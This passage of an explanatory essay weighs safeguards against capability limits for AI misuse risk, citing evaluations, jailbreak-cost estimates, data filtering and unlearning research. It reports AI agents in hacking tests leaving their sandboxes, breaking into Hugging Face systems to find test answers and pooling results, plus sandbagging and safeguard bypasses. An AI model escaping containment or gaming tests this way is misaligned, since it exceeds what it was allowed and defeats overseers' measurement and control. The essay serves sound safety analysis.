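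Redwood admits that 100 contractors can't match the whole community that publishes better scaffolds and training methods. It argues that they can still keep pace with lone attackers, because both can read the same publications. But this holds only at the time of the test, since attackers can later use methods that were published after it ended.

Redwood suggests two ways to deal with gains that arrive after testing. The developer can forecast them, or it can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the results become dangerous. The second approach depends on the model staying on the developer's own servers. If Larch jumps to 35% in a March retest, its developer can restrict access that week, but can do very little if the weights are already public.

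A helpful-only model may also underperform for reasons unrelated to its tools. It might keep an aversion to harmful tasks, which training on a mixture that includes some dangerous tasks will probably remove. It might sandbag only on a few important tasks, which general training could easily miss. Or it might imitate a person's approach when a less human method works better. Redwood mentions a set of research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent on human demonstrations could make it perform worse.

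No test covers all of this, so a developer also needs a safety margin, which it can base on evidence. In the AI Security Institute's illustration, each doubling of the token budget added a little over five percentage points to a model's success rate at hacking. Suppose Larch scores 20% with 10 million tokens, and its developer expects attackers to be able to use 80 million before the next retest. The budget would double three times, adding at least 15 points and raising the estimate to 35%, which is over the threshold. This developer's margin should be at least 15 points, because a new scaffold could add more, though the gain per doubling would differ on another task.

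Safeguards need a separate test in which skilled people try to get past them. Counting refusals is not enough, and Bowen and colleagues recommend testing robustness as well. The result is again a lower bound on the danger, because the testers won't find every bypass. The two shortfalls multiply, so if attackers get twice as many real attempts past the safeguards as the testers did, and each attempt succeeds twice as often as estimated, the true risk is four times the estimate.

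### What current rules ask for

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Bowen and colleagues report that the Code's second draft would have made companies compare a model's risk with and without mitigations. Under the final Code of July 2025, companies should also address weak elicitation by matching what the relevant misusers could realistically achieve. They should leave a safety margin, whose size they choose, to account for under-elicitation, capability gains after the assessment, and safeguard bypass. These provisions cover both factors in the earlier formula, *a* and *c*.

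Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays two objections from Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety. Calvin objects that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and that its separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both as necessary for flexibility. A high hazard estimate therefore does less to commit the company to act than it did under the policy's first version, and more depends on whether outsiders can check the estimate.

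Thresholds also change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report. When a model is "below the threshold" in two successive reports, readers have to check whether the threshold is the same in both.

### How the two kinds of argument expire

The August report argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings, was low. Part of the case is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another part is that monitoring, sandboxes and similar measures would probably prevent serious harm if a model did misbehave. Although the hazard is the model's own conduct and not a user's, the case combines limited capabilities with safeguards, as an estimate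 of misuse does.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

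Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

While an argument from limited capability holds, clever wording can't defeat it, because the model has no hidden skill to elicit. But every better model, better scaffold or larger token budget weakens the argument. If Larch's success rate is 20% and each year's tools multiply it by 1.25, it passes 30% in the second year even if nobody attacks the model. After that, the developer can't restore the old argument for the same model. It needs a new one, usually based on safeguards, which must work by the time the old argument fails. The METR team's doubts about monitoring are therefore more serious than their agreement about July's risk might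 suggest.

An argument that a model is safe because of its safeguards can hold for years and then fail as soon as somebody posts a working bypass. The developer can often repair the safeguard, as Anthropic did by training a classifier after the Amazon report. But some failures are harder to see. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, Anthropic disclosed that it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers for eleven months and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The old rating could be wrong even if the models' knowledge of chemistry had not changed.

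Developers may also find it hard to tell when a capability argument no longer holds. The same commentary notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning scores are too close to the maximum to show further progress. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on much more non-public data. In it, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

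### When the test itself is the hazard

A test with safeguards off and strong elicitation gives a capable model good tools, a large budget and no filters. In 2026, models in several such tests reached real computers. OpenAI runs its hacking tests without the classifiers that protect its products, to estimate its models' maximum skill and design safeguards to match. In July, models in one of these tests got out of their isolated environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

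The models were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents that drove the incident had also used an extremely large amount of reasoning. A good capability test requires heavy use of test-time compute, which here also gave the agents more opportunity to try things their instructions didn't cover.

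The incident also made the test's scores less reliable. Agents that should have worked separately pooled their discoveries, so a score no longer measured one agent's performance in a known set-up. Most already had the expected answer, which they could work out from public code, and OpenAI's grader didn't check whether they had found it in the intended way. Such a score would overstate their skill at the assigned problems. But the break-in was stronger evidence of hacking skill than many of those problems could have provided.

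Outside testers had similar trouble. According to OpenAI's (2026) post on third-party testing, Britain's AI Security Institute gave agents live internet access in late July, because a real attacker would have it, and turned off the classifiers. It then found 19 cases in which agents went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. The instructions named the permitted targets but didn't explain what the agents were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

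The security firm Irregular meant to keep its tests offline, but a configuration error connected them to the internet. In one exercise, a fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real website.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests that one outside partner had built. The models ran without their release safeguards and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a case from January, which it found only in August. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

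These incidents don't show that developers should leave the safeguards on during tests, since developers would then again confuse what a model won't do with what it can't. They do show that realism conflicts with containment, because internet access makes a test more like an attack but also makes escape easier. After the July incident, OpenAI isolated the model's weights, delayed some training, and began building stricter sandboxes with less internet access and closer monitoring. Some of these changes may lower scores in later tests. Monitoring should lower them less if it stops a run only when it leaves the permitted network, because the model can still attempt the task being measured.

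A helpful-only model is also worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that making one specially for testing adds a security risk and recommend tight access controls.

### Does the worst case overstate the risk?

Critics of worst-case testing can point out that very few users have a helpful-only model, a professional scaffold and a weekend of computing time. The July incident partly supports them, since OpenAI says the guardrails around its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. Anyone who treats the break-in as evidence of what an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber could do is mistaking a result about the model's capability for one about the whole system, including its safeguards.

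The size of the overstatement depends on who is trying. Suppose 1,000 people attempt the hazardous task with Larch, once each.

| Group | People | Success rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on, basic set-up | 900 | 2% | 18 |
| Bypass, basic set-up | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Safeguards on, strong set-up | 30 | 5.5% | 1.65 |
| Bypass, strong set-up | 10 | 55% | 5.5 |

The average success rate is about 3.7%, so the worst-case figure of 55% overstates the success rate of a typical attempt by a factor of about 15. When many small harms add up, as in petty fraud, the average is the better guide. A developer that used the worst case would probably block a lot of harmless work for little benefit.

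The average is much less reassuring if a single success could kill thousands of people. At least one of the ten people in the last row would almost certainly succeed, since the chance that all ten fail is 0.45 to the tenth power, or about one in 3,000. For that kind of hazard, the developer needs to know the worst-case rate and how many people could realistically achieve it.

The number in each row can also change much faster than a developer can repeat its tests. If someone published the wording of the bypass and everyone used it, the expected number of successes would rise from about 37 to 214, even though Larch's skill and everyone's tools stayed the same.

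## Choosing between safeguards and capability limits

A developer that knows whether it faces a bypass or a gain in skill still has to choose a remedy. It can strengthen its safeguards, or it can limit the model's capability by making the hazardous skill absent or unavailable. The earlier formula, success = *a* × *c*, suggests a rule for choosing:

1. Safeguards lower the chance that a system gives hazardous help (*a*).
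2. Capability limits lower how good that help can be (*c*).
3. A developer should therefore answer a bypass with better safeguards, and an unexpected gain in skill with a capability limit.

Lowering either factor lowers the product, so the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. When the bypass raised Larch's *a* from 0.1 to 1, Larch's success rate rose from 2% to 20%. The developer could return it to 2% by repairing the safeguard or by cutting *c* from 0.20 to 0.02. When better tools raised *c* to 0.55, the developer could return the rate to 2% by cutting *a* from 0.1 to about 0.036, which means stopping 96.4% of requests instead of 90%. The choice depends on how well each remedy works, how long it takes, and how much useful work it prevents.

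### A margin of blocked requests

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look very clearly safe. The harmless requests that they block as a result make up the safety margin. If a classifier slightly misjudges a dangerous request, it will probably still block it. A weak bypass may also get only these harmless requests through, which is how Anthropic described the one that Amazon's researchers reported in June.

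Because dangerous requests are rare, a wide margin can block many harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. Suppose Larch receives a million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. A narrow classifier stops 90 of the dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it stops 99 dangerous requests and 30,000 harmless ones. The wide margin therefore blocks 29,000 more harmless requests to stop nine more dangerous ones, or about 3,200 for each. That is worthwhile if any of the nine people making those requests could have caused a catastrophe, but not if they would only have received textbook chemistry.

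A fallback makes each mistaken flag less disruptive, since the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and told users whenever this happened. Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By contrast, Fable 5's undisclosed limits on help with AI research brought accusations of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

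The safeguards affected biologists much more than the 5% average suggests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked because it couldn't yet separate dangerous work from useful work precisely enough. The two can look very similar. For example, to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's alternative was to delay the model's release for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

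In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

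This episode shows a practical advantage of safeguards. Anthropic had already trained Fable 5 on biology, so it could make that knowledge available by changing a much smaller program. If the company had removed biology from the training data, it would have had to retrain the large model.

Releasing one model in two tiers, as with Fable and Mythos, uses the same advantage. Besides the Mythos version for cybersecurity defenders, Anthropic planned one for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber ones kept. A vetted user gets the model's full skill in one field, and the public gets it in every field the classifiers don't block. But the model still has all of its skills, so anyone who bypasses the safeguards or takes over a vetted user's account can use them.

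### What it costs to get past them

Whether safeguards lower *a* depends heavily on whose safeguards they are. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It then estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal bypass, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

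| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal bypass |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that works in every field tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

The strongest safeguards cost at least 240 times as much to break as the weakest. The dollar figures are better for comparing models than for predicting the cost of a real attack. They assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal bypasses. FAR.AI also held back some attacks, so the two models that withstood its tests could still be vulnerable to other attacks.

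FAR.AI argues that if one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will try another. If Larch has an *a* of 0.1 and a *c* of 0.55, the formula gives an attacker a 5.5% chance of success. The same attacker would succeed 20% of the time with a less capable rival that has a *c* of 0.20 and no working safeguards. When such a rival is available, Larch's safeguards protect the public much less than its own test results suggest. This would not be true if the rival lacked the skill altogether.

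Refusal rates can greatly overstate the strength of a safeguard. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct harmful request. They then tried three bypasses, which took between 15 minutes and two and a half hours, and each succeeded 98–100% of the time in every field. The model also kept nearly all its skill in biology, chemistry and coding. A developer who counted only direct refusals would have put *a* at 0, when it was close to 1 for anyone with a bypass.

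One of those bypasses had already circulated publicly for an earlier DeepSeek model. The researchers ran their tests on DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could still add a filter, but it can't fix copies that people have downloaded.

The first premise is therefore true of well-built safeguards but means little for weak ones. Even good safeguards barely change *c* for anyone who gets past them, which is the main reason to consider leaving a dangerous skill out of the model.

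### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data is the most direct capability limit, because a model can't recall information it was never trained on. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list. This removed about 8% of the main training text and 9% of a smaller, more specialised collection used last in training. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in that last collection and restored nearly half of them. This two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

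On the standard multiple-choice test of hazard-related biology, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so scores can overstate what a model knows. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than guessing on this second test, and they showed no visible loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

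The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models whose protection was added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is still not a very large amount. The retraining took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and someone who can do that can probably continue for longer. The researchers expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power, since the standard hazard test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering may therefore limit recovery of the skill to people with money and expert help.

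Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, thefraction was about 1/30. The model trained without the medical words scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, did slightly worse in biology, and did no worse in other subjects.

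The effect grew with model size across the tested range. That is encouraging, but the largest model was tiny by commercial standards, and medical knowledge is only a proxy for weapons knowledge.

Rathi and Radford found that removing medical words from a model's training data made it better at learning to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the filtered models refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often. Removing whole documents worked much worse, because those models refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer can therefore limit capability without weakening safeguards, at least when filtering out words rather than whole documents.

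Filtering training data reduces a model's usefulness most where the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous. A vaccine researcher needs some of what a biological filter removes. In computer security, the overlap may be too large for filtering to work at all, since a defender has to understand attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an unresolved question, along with whether dangerous skills can emerge from harmless training data. Larch's break-in probably relied mostly on ordinary programming and network administration. It's hard to think of documents that its developer could have removed to prevent the break-in while keeping the model useful for software work.

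O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works much better for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, than for general tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic language sometimes found it easier to elicit such language from the resulting models.

### How a gap fills up again

A search tool or a user's prompt can supply facts that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking, a protection applied after training, stopped models from using the abstracts by disrupting how they process such material internally. But it quickly failed when the researchers trained the models further, even on unrelated text. None of their defences held against retraining combined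 with supplied documents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, also warns that online retrieval can supply what training left out.

A new tool can make an old hazard estimate wrong even if the model hasn't changed. If filtering had cut Larch's *c* on the toxin question to 0.02, and a search tool released a year later raised it to 0.15, the old estimate would be too low by a factor of 7.5.

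O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model would add little, because a person could also find any material that a search tool can find. That seems right for a single fact, but it is less convincing for a task that requires finding 50 papers, noticing which ones conflict, and turning the rest into a plan, which a novice can't do just by having access to a library.

A developer that keeps its weights private could take advantage of the weakness by offering the public a filtered model and connecting it to a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users. This resembles the two tiers of Fable and Mythos, but bypassing the public version's safeguards would unlock much less. O'Brien and colleagues suggest the arrangement without testing it, and a model with access to the database may still perform worse than one that learned the subject thoroughly in training.

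### Trying to make a model forget

Unlearning adjusts a model's weights until the model fails questions on a hazardous topic but still answers others. It would be more convenient than filtering because a developer could apply it to a finished model, but the knowledge tends to come back.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers took models that had undergone unlearning, retrained them on some of the forgotten facts, and tested them on others. Accuracy returned almost to its original level, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it. Retraining still recovered much of the forgotten material after more aggressive unlearning, even when that unlearning had reduced accuracy to 25% on subjects the model was supposed to keep.

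Later results are similar. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known methods it tested prevented a model from relearning hazardous biology. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites the conclusion that unlearning is about as fragile as ordinary safety training. Rathi and Radford found that restoring medical skill took 13 times fewer tokens in an unlearned model than in a model trained without the medical words. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes a more durable method, but tests it only against retraining and warns developers not to treat unlearning as a complete guarantee.

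The second premise therefore holds much better for filtering than for unlearning. An unlearned model has a low *c* as released, but a little training is often enough to make it high. The skill is latent, so a developer who reports it as absent makes the same mistake as Larch's testers. Unlearning may still be worthwhile on a model that outsiders can't retrain.

### Limits on tools and computing

A developer can also leave the skill in the weights and restrict what makes it effective, such as web access, a command line, or the number of tokens a customer can use on one task. A token limit might work, because no model finished the AI Security Institute's 32-step network exercise with fewer than 30 million tokens. But a limit below that would also stop a company from running a long security check on its own systems, and an attacker might get around it by saving the model's notes and continuing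 from another account.

Goemans and colleagues consider controls at cloud computing companies, which could verify customers' identities, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computing. Identity checks may conflict with privacy rules, and scanning is hard when customers run confidential work. Unusual patterns help detect misuse only if misuse needs far more computing than ordinary work, which may not be true for long. Goemans and colleagues think the measures look most promising together. For example, a company might inspect specific records only when it sees both a content warning and a jump in computing, and the verified customer's business doesn't explain them. They acknowledge that nobody has studied in depth whether this would be practical.

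### When anyone can download the model

Publishing the weights removes most of these options. Classifiers, fallbacks, access tiers and token caps run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with a downloaded copy. Refusal training is part of the weights, but anyone with modest skill can remove it, as earlier experiments showed. Of the measures here, filtering the training data has the best record of surviving further training, although people can still give the model documents containing what was filtered out.

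A developer can't match the remedy to the failure if it can't change the model after release. It can't strengthen the safeguards when someone finds a bypass, or reduce the model's skill or the computing available to it when someone builds a better scaffold. It therefore has to set both the safeguards and the capability limits before release, with a margin for tools that don't exist yet.

Open models also affect developers who keep their weights private. Goemans and colleagues point out that extra computing can narrow the gap between open and private models. The open model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, a generally stronger private model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An open model may therefore soon have a skill that only one private model has today.

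### Keeping the strongest models inside

Withholding a model from the public is the most complete capability limit, and it can be temporary. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, while Anthropic held that its most capable models needed no pause if the company followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September, OpenAI had decided to release Astra broadly but limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

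A company can withhold a model from the public and still use it heavily itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used for coding and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never intended to sell, so withholding it wasn't necessarily a safety decision.

By November, people inside the companies were debating whether to make such an arrangement permanent. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described models that were very hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use and perhaps offer outsiders specialised products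 based on them, while others wanted to stop training new models.

The case for keeping a model internal is strongest for misuse. A few thousand employees, whom the company can vet and monitor, are much less likely to include a determined attacker than a billion users are. The company can also reverse the decision later. The drawback is that outsiders lose the benefits. If an unreleased model could help prove major theorems, for example, mathematicians outside the company couldn't use it on their own problems.

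Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Patel (2026) goes further in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, arguing that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to help build its successor, because if it misbehaves, it could corrupt the successor's training. Patel would require 90 days of public use before a company could use a model for that purpose. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would likewise bar companies from using models they haven't publicly released in their own research.

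Patel's argument rests on the claim that before a company uses a model to help build the next one, it must solve every problem it would have to solve for a public release. This seems mostly right about monitoring. If a company can't tell when a model is doing something dangerous for a customer, it has little reason to trust its monitoring of thousands of agents in its own data centre. The claim is less convincing about bypasses. If a skilled outsider can trick an otherwise well-behaved model into helping with a weapon, the model may be unsafe to sell but still fairly safe for its developers to use. Patel partly allows for this by giving companies time to build safeguards before the 90 days begin.

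Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different hazards in mind. Keeping a model internal protects against outsiders who would misuse it, but not against the model's own behaviour. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, began in an internal test.

### A bypass that yields nothing new

Larch's developer has confirmed the toxin report, but the answer Larch gave is in standard university textbooks. The benefit of a repair is the number of attempts it stops, multiplied by the difference in success rate between using the bypass and using other means. Here that difference is about zero, so even a perfect repair would prevent almost no harm.

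If the technique in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, Anthropic's repair made Fable 5 worse for programmers while adding little protection, though the company also had to get the model back online.

The developer should first check, on harder tasks, that the bypass is as narrow as it looks. If it is, the developer can include a repair in its next routine update and keep the repair only if it blocks few harmless requests. The developer might even stop blocking the textbook answer. A capability limit would make no sense here, because removing ordinary chemistry from Larch would hurt students without stopping an attacker who owns the textbook.

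### A bypass that opens a rare skill

Suppose instead that a later Larch model can complete a dangerous task 40% of the time with its safeguards off, while the best alternative succeeds 1% of the time. Fifty attempts with a working bypass would produce about 20 successes, compared with an average of 0.5 with the alternative. Waiting for a precise repair could then be worse than blocking a lot of harmless work.

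The developer could first send every request in the field to an older model, as Anthropic did with most biology requests at Fable 5's launch. A classifier can usually recognise a broad topic more easily than it can tell good uses from bad ones within that topic. The developer could then train a narrower classifier, test it against variants of the bypass, and gradually reopen the field. Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a bypass in the most severe class, and said in June that it was forming a team to watch for reports around the clock.

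If the bypass also disguises the topic, a broad classifier may miss it. The developer should then withdraw the model from the public and limit it to vetted users until the repair works. In this case, contrary to the rule, the best first response to a bypass may be to take the capability away from the public.

Cost estimates also have to be weighed against what the attacker expects to gain. A safeguard that costs more than $14,000 to break may deter a casual user, but not a criminal group that expects to steal millions. Once a developer has published the weights, it is too late for any of these measures. The developer should have filtered the training data or withheld the model.

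### A scaffold that needs no bypass

In the last case, a stranger publishes a scaffold that raises Larch's success rate on office networks from 20% to 55%. Larch has never refused this kind of request, because security professionals make it every day. Nobody has bypassed a safeguard, so the rule recommends a capability limit.

The available capability limits are poor. Retraining Larch without the skill would take months and might make it useless to defenders. A token cap might help a little. If each doubling of the token budget adds about five points to the success rate, as in the AI Security Institute's illustration, cutting the budget from 80 million tokens to 10 million would lower the rate from 55% to about 40%, still above the 30% threshold that Larch's developer set in advance. Restricting Larch's own tools would do little because the stranger's scaffold includes its own.

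A new safeguard would probably work better. To bring the overall success rate back to 20%, the developer would have to stop about 64% of attempts (1 − 20/55), and it could exempt security firms whose identity and business it has checked. This is again the opposite of what the rule recommends, because the developer would be responding to a gain in skill with a safeguard. The developer would also be changing its policy, so a request that needed no bypass before might need one afterward. The 64% is an average, and a skilled attacker would be more likely than others to get through.

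The developer also has to repeat its old tests with the new scaffold, which may improve its other models as much as it improved Larch. Goemans and colleagues recommend watching public code sites and agent leaderboards for such techniques. If the scaffold works equally well with a free open-weight model, attackers blocked from using it on Larch will mostly switch to that model.

For that situation, Goemans and colleagues recommend measures outside AI that make an attack harder whichever model the attacker uses. Their example is the US requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. For office networks, the nearest equivalent is to let defenders run Larch with the new scaffold on their own systems first and fix the weaknesses it finds. A capability limit on Larch would have prevented this.
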